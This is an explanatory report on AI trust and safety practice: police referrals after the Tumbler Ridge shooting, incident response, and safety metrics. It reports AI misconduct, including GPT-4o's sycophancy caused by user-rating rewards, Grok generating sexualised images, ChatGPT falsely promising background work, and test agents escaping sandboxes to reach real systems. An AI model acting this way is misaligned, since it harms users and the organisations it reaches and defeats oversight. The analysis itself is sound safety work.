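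OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but its staff may now find one even if the user hasn't stated a target, a means and a time. A man who writes that he will shoot his landlord on Friday with his father's rifle would meet both the old and new criteria. Suppose another user spends four days asking for descriptions of a school shooting, then asks how quickly police reach rural schools. He has named no school, weapon or date, so a reviewer could easily have closed his case under the old criteria. Under the new ones, she can treat his persistence and the question about police as evidence of danger.

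In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today. But the attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, a long time for a danger that is supposed to be imminent. If the new criteria cover the account's messages from June, they probably also cover many people who will never attack anyone.

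The letter also dates OpenAI's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the changes came before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rereading 5,000 such accounts at ten minutes each would take one reviewer about 140 working days, or a team of 28 about a week. It is reasonable to expect a company to do this kind of review whenever it lowers its standard for calling the police, because the old standard may have left dangerous people unreported.

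O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for flagging violence. The company also promised to refer distressed users to local help.

### The lawsuits and the therapist's duty to warn

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Victims' families filed the first seven. School staff and students filed 30 more in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month, seeking compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence.

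OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. It has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's law. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy over the chats, though she allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons.

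One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a therapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

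The plaintiff argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. There are practical differences too:

| | Therapist | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the threat | A trained person | Software, and a reviewer only if the software flags it |
| Knowledge of the person | Can ask questions and may know their history | Has the written conversation, which may be long and candid |
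| Number of people | Dozens of patients | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Ability to protect a victim | May know the victim's name and town | May know neither |

These differences are a strong argument against a duty that covers every chat, because no employee reads most chats. They matter less once staff have read a conversation and judged it dangerous, because the company then knows about a threat and can warn somebody, as a therapist can. A duty that began only after such a review would be fairer, but it would give companies a reason to review fewer chats, because they couldn't be liable for threats their staff never saw.

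The comparison may not help the plaintiffs much even if the court accepts it. The therapist's duty, as OpenAI describes it, applies to a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person". The published accounts of the June 2025 messages mention scenarios of gun violence but no named victim. OpenAI's current criteria are broader than that duty because they allow a referral without a named target.

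### What the law requires

Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent, and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the US. The American Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving users' messages to the government. It permits disclosure, but doesn't require it, in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

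It isn't settled whether this Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited it as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats secret, but Judge Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. If a court rules that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, it won't stop companies from giving chats to police in less urgent cases, and users' privacy will depend more on the companies' own policies.

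In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime may have already happened or may only be likely, so this standard is lower than OpenAI's. If ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, as some lawyers argue, OpenAI could be required to report a threat in Ireland that it would not have to report in Ohio.

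Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). PaNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and provides for crisis protocols covering self-harm, suicide and violence. A safety campaigner quoted in the article thought the bill's effect would depend on details still to come. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

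Van Dort proposes a compulsory reporting system for threats, modelled on the one for child abuse. Companies would send content that their software flags as a serious threat to a tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the decision away from companies, which have commercial reasons both to protect users' privacy and to avoid lawsuits.

The volume of reports could overwhelm the experts, though. The chatbot in the earlier example produced 1,086 flagged cases a day, most of them harmless, which is almost 400,000 a year from one company. Companies that risked fines for failing to report would probably send every flagged case. A duty to report only cases that trained reviewers consider serious would produce far fewer reports but leave much of the decision with the companies.

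### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. OpenAI then made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, an annual rate of over 800, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure.

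Growth in ChatGPT's audience can't account for such a large increase. The looser criteria probably explain part of it, and the company may also have improved its detection, hired more reviewers or become more cautious after Tumbler Ridge. The two figures may also count different things.

Rijo lists several details that OpenAI left out when it announced the total. Each would answer a different question:

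| Missing detail | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Arrests and charges | How often police found a real danger |
| Threats against specific people, compared with broader plots | What kinds of danger OpenAI detects |
| Totals for earlier quarters | Whether referrals rose suddenly or gradually |
| Countries and agencies | Where users are most likely to have police at the door |
| The number of users or chats behind the referrals | How selective the company is |

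Without these details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. If police found a serious danger in 150 of the cases, OpenAI would be choosing accurately but might be missing many others by being too strict. If police found a serious danger in only five, OpenAI would have sent them to 195 people who posed no serious threat. Even arrests are an imperfect measure, because police may prevent an attack without arresting anyone, or arrest someone who would never have acted.

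OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about an arrest in Brazil. The reports show that some referrals lead to police action, but OpenAI chose both examples, so readers can learn little from them about its other referrals.

Less is known about other companies' practice. The duty to report child abuse material applies to Anthropic and Google too. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to volunteer information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic's investigators sometimes share what they learn about harmful operations with governments. Neither policy explains how staff would judge one user's frightening conversation, which OpenAI's criteria do address.

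### Two men whom OpenAI reported

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a recent breakup. He went on to threaten to rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), he described waiting for her outside her gym with flowers and a gun. He also told the chatbot that she didn't know about the threats.

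OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that officers checked on the woman and learned he had been harassing her by phone and text, and that she had kept screenshots. The officers arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation and no prison time.

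The Brazilian case is less clear. A 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported the discussions to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

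His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because replies can change the meaning of a message. For example, a message such as "Then he waits until the boy is asleep" sounds like a plan when read alone, but it could be an answer to "What does the villain do next?" The replies might also show that the chatbot encouraged him, which would matter to his defence and to anyone assessing OpenAI's responsibility.

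The Florida officers also received only one side of the conversation. They could compare it with the woman's screenshots, but a suspect who has told nobody else about his thoughts may have no other evidence to put his words in context. A company that refers a user should send the replies along with the messages unless the law prevents it. The company already has the replies, and leaving them out could mislead police and keep an innocent person in jail.

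### The argument for calling the police

The case for referrals rests on four claims:

1. The company knows something about the danger that other people don't.
2. What the user wrote makes violence considerably more likely.
3. Police can do something useful with the information.
4. The harm that referrals prevent is greater than the harm they cause when they are wrong.

Other people often have some warning. Van Rootselaar had reportedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and the Florida woman was already afraid of her former boyfriend. But each person may know only part of what is happening. To understand how much danger the woman was in, police needed both her knowledge of the harassment and OpenAI's knowledge of the plan.

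The claim that chats predict violence has the weakest support. Suppose 2,000 users describe shootings over several days and two of them later attack someone. Only one in a thousand of the users who fit the pattern would have become violent. After an attack, the pattern seems much more predictive than it was, because the other 1,998 users never appear in the news. Supporters of referrals can reply that investigators don't report everyone who describes a shooting. If they picked out 20 users who also had a weapon or a target, and both attackers were among them, the rate would be one in ten. A rate that high is a good reason to act, but OpenAI hasn't published the outcomes that would show whether its investigators can choose so well.

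Police may also be unable to do much. Writing about violence is often legal, and an officer who visits a teenager may be told it was fiction. Officers can't watch someone for eight months because of a few chats. They may not know where the user is, and Futurism has asked how OpenAI works out users' precise locations. But a visit can reveal guns in the house, involve the family or warn the intended victim. The Florida case shows how much police can do with a named target and a second source of evidence. Nobody can establish whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack.

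The balance of harms can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *q* the chance that police would prevent the violence, *H* the harm of the attack and *F* the harm of a mistaken referral. A referral does more good than harm when

p × q × H > (1 − p) × F

When a company should call the police depends partly on how the police behave. Suppose a murder is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit from a polite officer, and police would prevent 30% of the murders they hear about. A referral is then justified if the threat has more than a 0.33% chance of being real. At that threshold, almost everyone the company reports could be harmless. If a mistaken referral instead leads to weeks in jail, and this is 20 times as bad as the visit, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

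Futurism raises the problem of swatters, who provoke armed police raids on other people. A swatter could open an account in a victim's name and type threats until the company called the police. Staff can reduce this risk by checking the account's age and payment details, and by telling police how sure they are of the user's identity.

Fear of the police may also keep people from talking to the chatbot at all. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might hide them and miss a chance to be talked out of acting or directed to a doctor. Counts of mistaken referrals won't include this harm, because the company never reports the people it affects. The actual risk to each user is tiny, at about one referral a quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users, but people respond to the risk they perceive.

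The argument for reporting is convincing when a user names a victim and is preparing to act. It is much weaker when someone only describes violent scenes, because it then depends heavily on an unproven ability to predict violence. In those cases, contacting a police unit that specialises in assessing threats, where one exists, would be better than having a patrol car sent.

### Why self-harm is different

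In August 2025 OpenAI was willing to refer threats against other people to the police, but not cases of self-harm, citing users' privacy. In its April 2026 statement, it again mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others.

There are good reasons to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk. Someone who threatens a neighbour can't reasonably expect the company to keep the threat secret when doing so endangers the neighbour, but a suicidal user is the person in danger. Calling the police may also make things worse. Readers who objected to OpenAI's policy on threats pointed out that armed officers often lack training in calming a mental health crisis, and that concern is stronger when the only person at risk is the one they have come to help.

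By the estimate given earlier, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Referring 1% of them to police would mean 13,500 calls a week, more than 800 times as many as OpenAI's recent referrals for violence.

The argument for sending police is persuasive when a user has clearly begun a suicide attempt and nobody else can reach them. Privacy is worth little to someone who dies, and doctors sometimes break confidentiality to prevent a suicide. But this doesn't justify sending police to everyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, because many of them might stop talking about those thoughts. OpenAI has instead arranged to contact people who know the user.

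### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI notifies parents about a teenager in acute distress only if they have linked their account to the teenager's. It sends these notices by email, text message, push notification or all three. Since July 2026, linked parents also receive an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company is working on alerts for temporary suspensions too.

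A parent can do things a company can't, such as sit with a child through the night or lock away medicines and guns. But some parents are the cause of the distress. If a 15-year-old writes that his father beats him and he wants to die, a notice to the father could put him in more danger. The reviewer who reads the chat should be able to withhold the notice and contact a child protection service instead. Notices to parents also don't help teenagers whose parents never linked an account, and these teenagers may have the least support at home.

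OpenAI lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom it may alert if the user seems to be at risk of self-harm. The user has agreed to this beforehand, which removes most of the privacy objection, and a friend is less frightening than a police officer. However, isolated people may have nobody to name. A contact can also become unsuitable, for example after a bad divorce, so the company should occasionally ask users whether their choice is still right.

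A notice to a parent might have been an option in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to Judge Corley's order, Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in July 2026, closing a teenager's account over violence would trigger an alert to a linked parent, without anyone having to decide whether an attack was imminent. The alert would have reached her family only if a parent had linked the account, and it could not have covered her second account, which OpenAI didn't know about.

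## How teams respond when the AI product itself causes harm

Warnings, bans and calls to the police each deal with one user. They can't fix a fault in the model or one of its features, which may affect everyone who uses the product.

When an AI product itself causes harm, the people involved are usually victims, so the company should warn them instead of investigating them. A fault is also hard to recognise from one conversation, because a single bad answer might be a fluke. Fixing the fault changes the product for everyone, whereas banning a scammer doesn't affect other customers. For example, a filter that blocks all questions about painkillers also blocks a parent whose child has a fever.

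### From the first report to the review

In the earlier example, a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to 50 people an hour, and the team found out after 20 hours. Suppose the team found out from a pharmacist, who wrote to customer support after a customer showed her the answer. The support agent would have to recognise that this wasn't an ordinary complaint and know whom to call.

An engineer then tries to reproduce the fault. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get a correct answer one minute and a dangerous one the next. If a fraction *f* of answers are wrong, the chance that *n* tests all look fine is

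(1 − f)ⁿ

If 15% of the answers are wrong, an engineer who asks the same question five times has a 44% chance of seeing nothing unusual and closing the report. She needs to ask 19 times to bring that chance below 5%, or about 300 times if only 1% of the answers are wrong. She also has to find out what triggers the fault. It may appear only in Spanish, or only since yesterday's update, and the cause determines who is in danger and how to stop the harm.

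The team grades the severity, starting with the worst plausible grade, and puts one person in charge. Kumakaw calls this person the "single-threaded owner", meaning someone who works on nothing else until the incident is over. The Google slides give the role four duties:

| Duty | What it involves | In the painkiller example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Assemble the response teams, organise their work and lead the strategy | Bring in a doctor, a model engineer, a lawyer and the support team |
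| Communicate | Run the main channels, keep one live document of the facts, and notify executives | Record that the fault affects Spanish only, so that nobody repeats the tests |
| Control | Set priorities according to risk, create extra workstreams and speed up slow ones | Stop the bad answers before looking for their cause |
| Connect | Understand the risks, find effects on other products and notice gaps between teams | Ask whether the company's voice assistant uses the same model |

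Without one person in charge, two teams may change the model's behaviour at the same time and be unable to tell which change worked. Each may also assume that the other has contacted the lawyers.

Containment means limiting the harm before anyone knows its cause. Once it has begun, the company should warn the 1,000 people who received the bad answer. It can search stored conversations for the wrong dose and tell those users to stop taking the drug and call a poison centre. It should do this even if lawyers worry that the message admits fault, because some of the people who took the dose can still get treatment. The company can't reach users whose conversations it doesn't store. It may also have to report the incident to regulators within legal deadlines.

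Engineers repair the product by removing the cause of the fault. They need as many tests to confirm the repair as they needed to find the fault, because five correct answers in a row are weak evidence that the repair worked.

In a review afterwards, the team should establish why the tests before launch missed the fault and why nobody noticed it for 20 hours, then decide who will change what by which date. Blaming one engineer's mistake is of little use, because the next engineer can make the same mistake.

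### Ways to contain a fault

A team can usually choose among several means of containment. The speeds below are rough, and depend on what the company has prepared.

| Means | Typical speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The model may ignore the new instruction in some chats and apply it too broadly in others |
| Add a filter | Hours to days | It blocks harmless requests, and users may get past it by rewording theirs |
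| Switch off the feature | Minutes, if engineers have built a switch | Everyone loses the feature |
| Return to the previous model | About a day | Users lose the update's improvements, and the old model's faults return |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Training may introduce new faults, so the company has to repeat its tests |

A new system prompt for the company's own chatbot also has no effect for businesses that use the model through an API and write their own instructions.

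A fast, partial fix can reduce harm while a slower one is under way. If returning to the previous model takes 24 hours, another 1,200 people will receive the dangerous dose in the meantime. If engineers change the system prompt within an hour and this prevents 70% of the bad answers, the number falls to 395. A filter that takes two hours to build but stops 95% would do better, reducing the number to 155, but it would also block ordinary questions about medicines from thousands of people. That is acceptable for one day when lives are at risk, but it would not be if the fault only made the chatbot swear.

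### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's unusually detailed review of its own failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

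The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Some users prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

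In a hypothetical example, an honest answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI ran several checks before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add details about the results:

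| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | The update was among the best of many candidate versions |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
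| Test for sycophancy | The launch process had none |

The A/B test measured whether people liked the model. Flattery makes people like a model, so it raised the score that might otherwise have revealed the problem. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions, and in its review, OpenAI calls its decision to launch the update "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, and the channel existed before the launch, OpenAI had correctly diagnosed the problem and lacked only a measurement to support the diagnosis.

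The withdrawal took less than a week:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded that the update had failed |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

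Users had complained immediately. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to look for the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator was also looking for it, and posted that he had extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and compared them. But OpenAI concluded in its review that the training had caused the flattery, so a new prompt could reduce the fault without removing it.

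OpenAI sensibly used a quick measure on Sunday night and a more thorough one on Monday, but the late-March version it restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The company withdrew the April update within days, but it didn't replace the March version until August, more than three months later, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions.

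A test for sycophancy would have shown OpenAI that the March version was sycophantic too. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article doesn't link each case to a model version, so readers can't tell from it how many of these crises an older version would have prevented.

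OpenAI's first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller review of 2 May changed the launch process itself. OpenAI said it would:

- treat faults such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
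- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations

These changes address the decision that went wrong, but the pressure for growth behind it remained. Testers who think a popular model feels wrong still have to argue against usage targets. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

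### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. Users on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's public account to alter it. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

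Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They had AI models classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million showed women in a sexualised way, or about 8,000 an hour.

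CCDH, the campaign group that had tested OpenAI's reporting form, estimated three million sexualised images, using a broader definition that included men, children and anyone in swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which suggests about 23,000 in total. Allowing only for sampling error, that total could be between 19,000 and 28,000.

In the first of two steps, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 January 2026. Critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The limit significantly reduced the number of images, but it left the fault in place for anyone willing to pay.

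On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW quotes the company as saying that this applied to paying users too. X also announced a block on creating such images in places where they are illegal (PBS, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026). Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

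Nine Reuters journalists tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Test | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 requests that Grok complied with in the first test, the journalists had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. The lower rate in the second test is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The journalists gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Refusing was therefore technically possible, and xAI either hadn't trained Grok to refuse or hadn't added a filter that worked.

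The restrictions ended the flood on X but did not stop the production of such images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting them. X had mainly restricted one route to the image generator. In a case like this, the safer first step is to switch off edits to photographs of people on every route, and restore them when tests show that the model refuses to produce such images. Users would have lost a popular feature for some days, but the harm was irreversible, and Grok was posting the evidence in public, so confirming the fault required no investigation.

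Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points to a lack of preparation. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, too few to keep one person on duty around the clock, which takes more than four full-time employees. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. X had published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

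Regulators acted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia lifted its block after X announced the new restrictions. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. California's attorney general ordered X and xAI on 16 January to stop generating such images, and the European Commission announced an investigation of X on 26 January.

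Final decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no provisional findings. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a weakness in the age checks that keep children from pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December, the same week that an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

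The temporary blocks probably mattered more than the possible fines to a team in the middle of an incident. A country can block a product within days, and X had a reason to act while the blocks were in force. A fine a year later can only affect how the company prepares for the next incident.

### Finding faults that nobody reports

Many faults are less visible than Grok's images, which were public, or ChatGPT's flattery, which was obvious to millions of people. A user may not know that an answer is wrong, or may give up and close the chat. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models as judges to look for such failures.

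The judges read old ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data for improvement. They look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then consider whether ChatGPT could have caused the change. They don't need a list of faults to expect. For each fault, a judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and scores the severity from 0 (no fault) to 7. Software then groups similar faults so staff can see patterns instead of thousands of separate complaints.

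The faults they found include these:

- A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named a different earthquake and insisted that there had been none near the user.
- ChatGPT wrote a small program for a spreadsheet that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. It offered no backup, and the user lost all their data.
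- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. After hours of waiting, the user learned that it couldn't do the work at all.
- A user asked for help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT first advised against asking for money and then helped.

In the last example, engineers have to find out why the model gave in, and the safety team has to decide whether the user is a scammer. The judge flagged the conversation only because the pleas for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

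Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Searching these conversations is therefore a good way to find new kinds of fault, but not to measure how many faults there are. For example, if moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation compared with 2% of the rest, the search would miss about 90% of all violations.

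Sheahan checked the method by comparing models. Using only the conversations, the judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched users' reports and the results of OpenAI's own tests. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, an earlier reasoning model, and o3 was better than the still older o1. The stronger judges found more of the real faults and graded severity more accurately. But the test set contained a higher proportion of bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so precision is probably lower in practice.

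The GPT-4o case shows a weakness in this method. A user may be delighted for weeks after a chatbot convinces them that they are a genius, and a search for worsening moods could miss all of those conversations. A company could partly fix this by also giving the judges a random sample of conversations in which users seem happy, and by looking for sudden changes after each update.

### When an agent acts before anyone can intervene

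A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it, so the user and the company have some time to catch it. An agent acts on its mistakes itself, and Kumakaw notes that agents reduce the role of the human in the loop.

The damage depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to stop it:

damage = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

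Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 200 files a minute. An alarm sounds after two minutes, the person on call needs ten more to understand it, and stopping the agent takes another three. By then the customer has lost 3,000 files. Faster staff would help a little, but a rule that pauses the agent after 20 deletions would limit the loss to 20 files. Keeping deleted files in a folder for 30 days would make even those recoverable.

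The company therefore has to build much of the containment before the incident. It can also require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as sending money. But if it asks too often, users will start to click "yes" without reading. Stopping an agent is also risky because it may leave a task half finished, for example with a customer's records deleted from one system but not yet copied to the next.

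In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The law firm Lowenstein compared how the two companies noticed and disclosed the incidents. Public reports indicate that OpenAI realised its own test was responsible about a week after its agent got out. By then, the affected organisation had already contacted the FBI.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic found incidents there, told the affected organisations within days and went public on 30 July. While it reviewed its testing systems, it also halted the cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

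OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover incidents at a competitor, which is a strong argument for publishing before a company has finished its own review. Anthropic's search of old records was more useful than waiting for a victim to complain, but it came only after the harm. The model detected that it had reached a real system and stopped by itself in only one of the incidents.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A company can't put a separate person in charge of each incident, so it has to rank them, as it ranks flagged conversations, and reserve a full response for the few that could do serious harm.

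## How performance is measured and reported

To measure how well its trust and safety work succeeds, a company has to estimate how much harm its systems never flagged, but most published figures cover only the harm it caught.

### Six measures and how they can mislead

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are truly harmful | It rises if the company flags only the most obvious cases |
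| Recall | The share of truly harmful cases that the system flags | The company doesn't know how many cases it missed |
| Prevalence | The estimated share of all use that is harmful, flagged or not | It depends on whether the company counts users, chats or answers |
| Time to action | The time between a flag or report and the company's decision | A short median can hide some very long waits |
| Reversals on appeal | The share of appealed decisions that the company overturns | It leaves out everyone who never appeals |
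| Harm after a missed case | Deaths, injuries and losses caused by users whom the company missed or cleared | The company hears about few of them |

Suppose 1,000 people have 10,000 chats with a model, and one person asks for malware in 50 of those chats. The model refuses in 48 of them and gives a harmful answer in the other two. Prevalence is 0.1% if the company counts users, 0.5% if it counts chats and 0.02% if it counts chats with a harmful answer. All three figures are correct, so a company that publishes only one should say which it chose.

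Time to action depends on when measurement starts. In the warehouse example, the classifier raised a flag on the ninth day. If the company measured from that flag, it might report a response within hours and leave out the nine days.

Counting the harm that follows missed cases comes closest to measuring what the team is trying to prevent. After an attack, a company can check whether the attacker had an account and what its staff did about it. Suppose it checks ten attackers in a year and finds that its software had flagged four. That suggests a recall of 40% for the worst cases, but with so few attackers the true figure could easily be from 12% to 74%. Such checks also miss most suicides and frauds, because nobody tells the company that the person used its product.

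### Why recall needs a random sample

A company can't work out its recall from flagged cases alone, because they don't show how many harmful chats the system missed. When reviewers find 20 harmful chats among 100 flagged ones, recall is 80% if the system missed 5 other harmful chats, but 10% if it missed 180.

A team can estimate recall by drawing chats at random from all traffic, including unflagged ones. Reviewers label each chat without knowing what the software decided. Estimated recall is the share of the chats they label harmful that the software had flagged.

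Suppose a random sample of 10,000 chats contains 3 violations. The estimated prevalence is 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006% to 0.09%. For a chatbot that handles 100 million chats a day, the estimate is 30,000 violations a day, but the real number could be as low as 6,000 or as high as 88,000. If the software flagged two of the three violations, its estimated recall would be 67%, with an interval from 9% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful.

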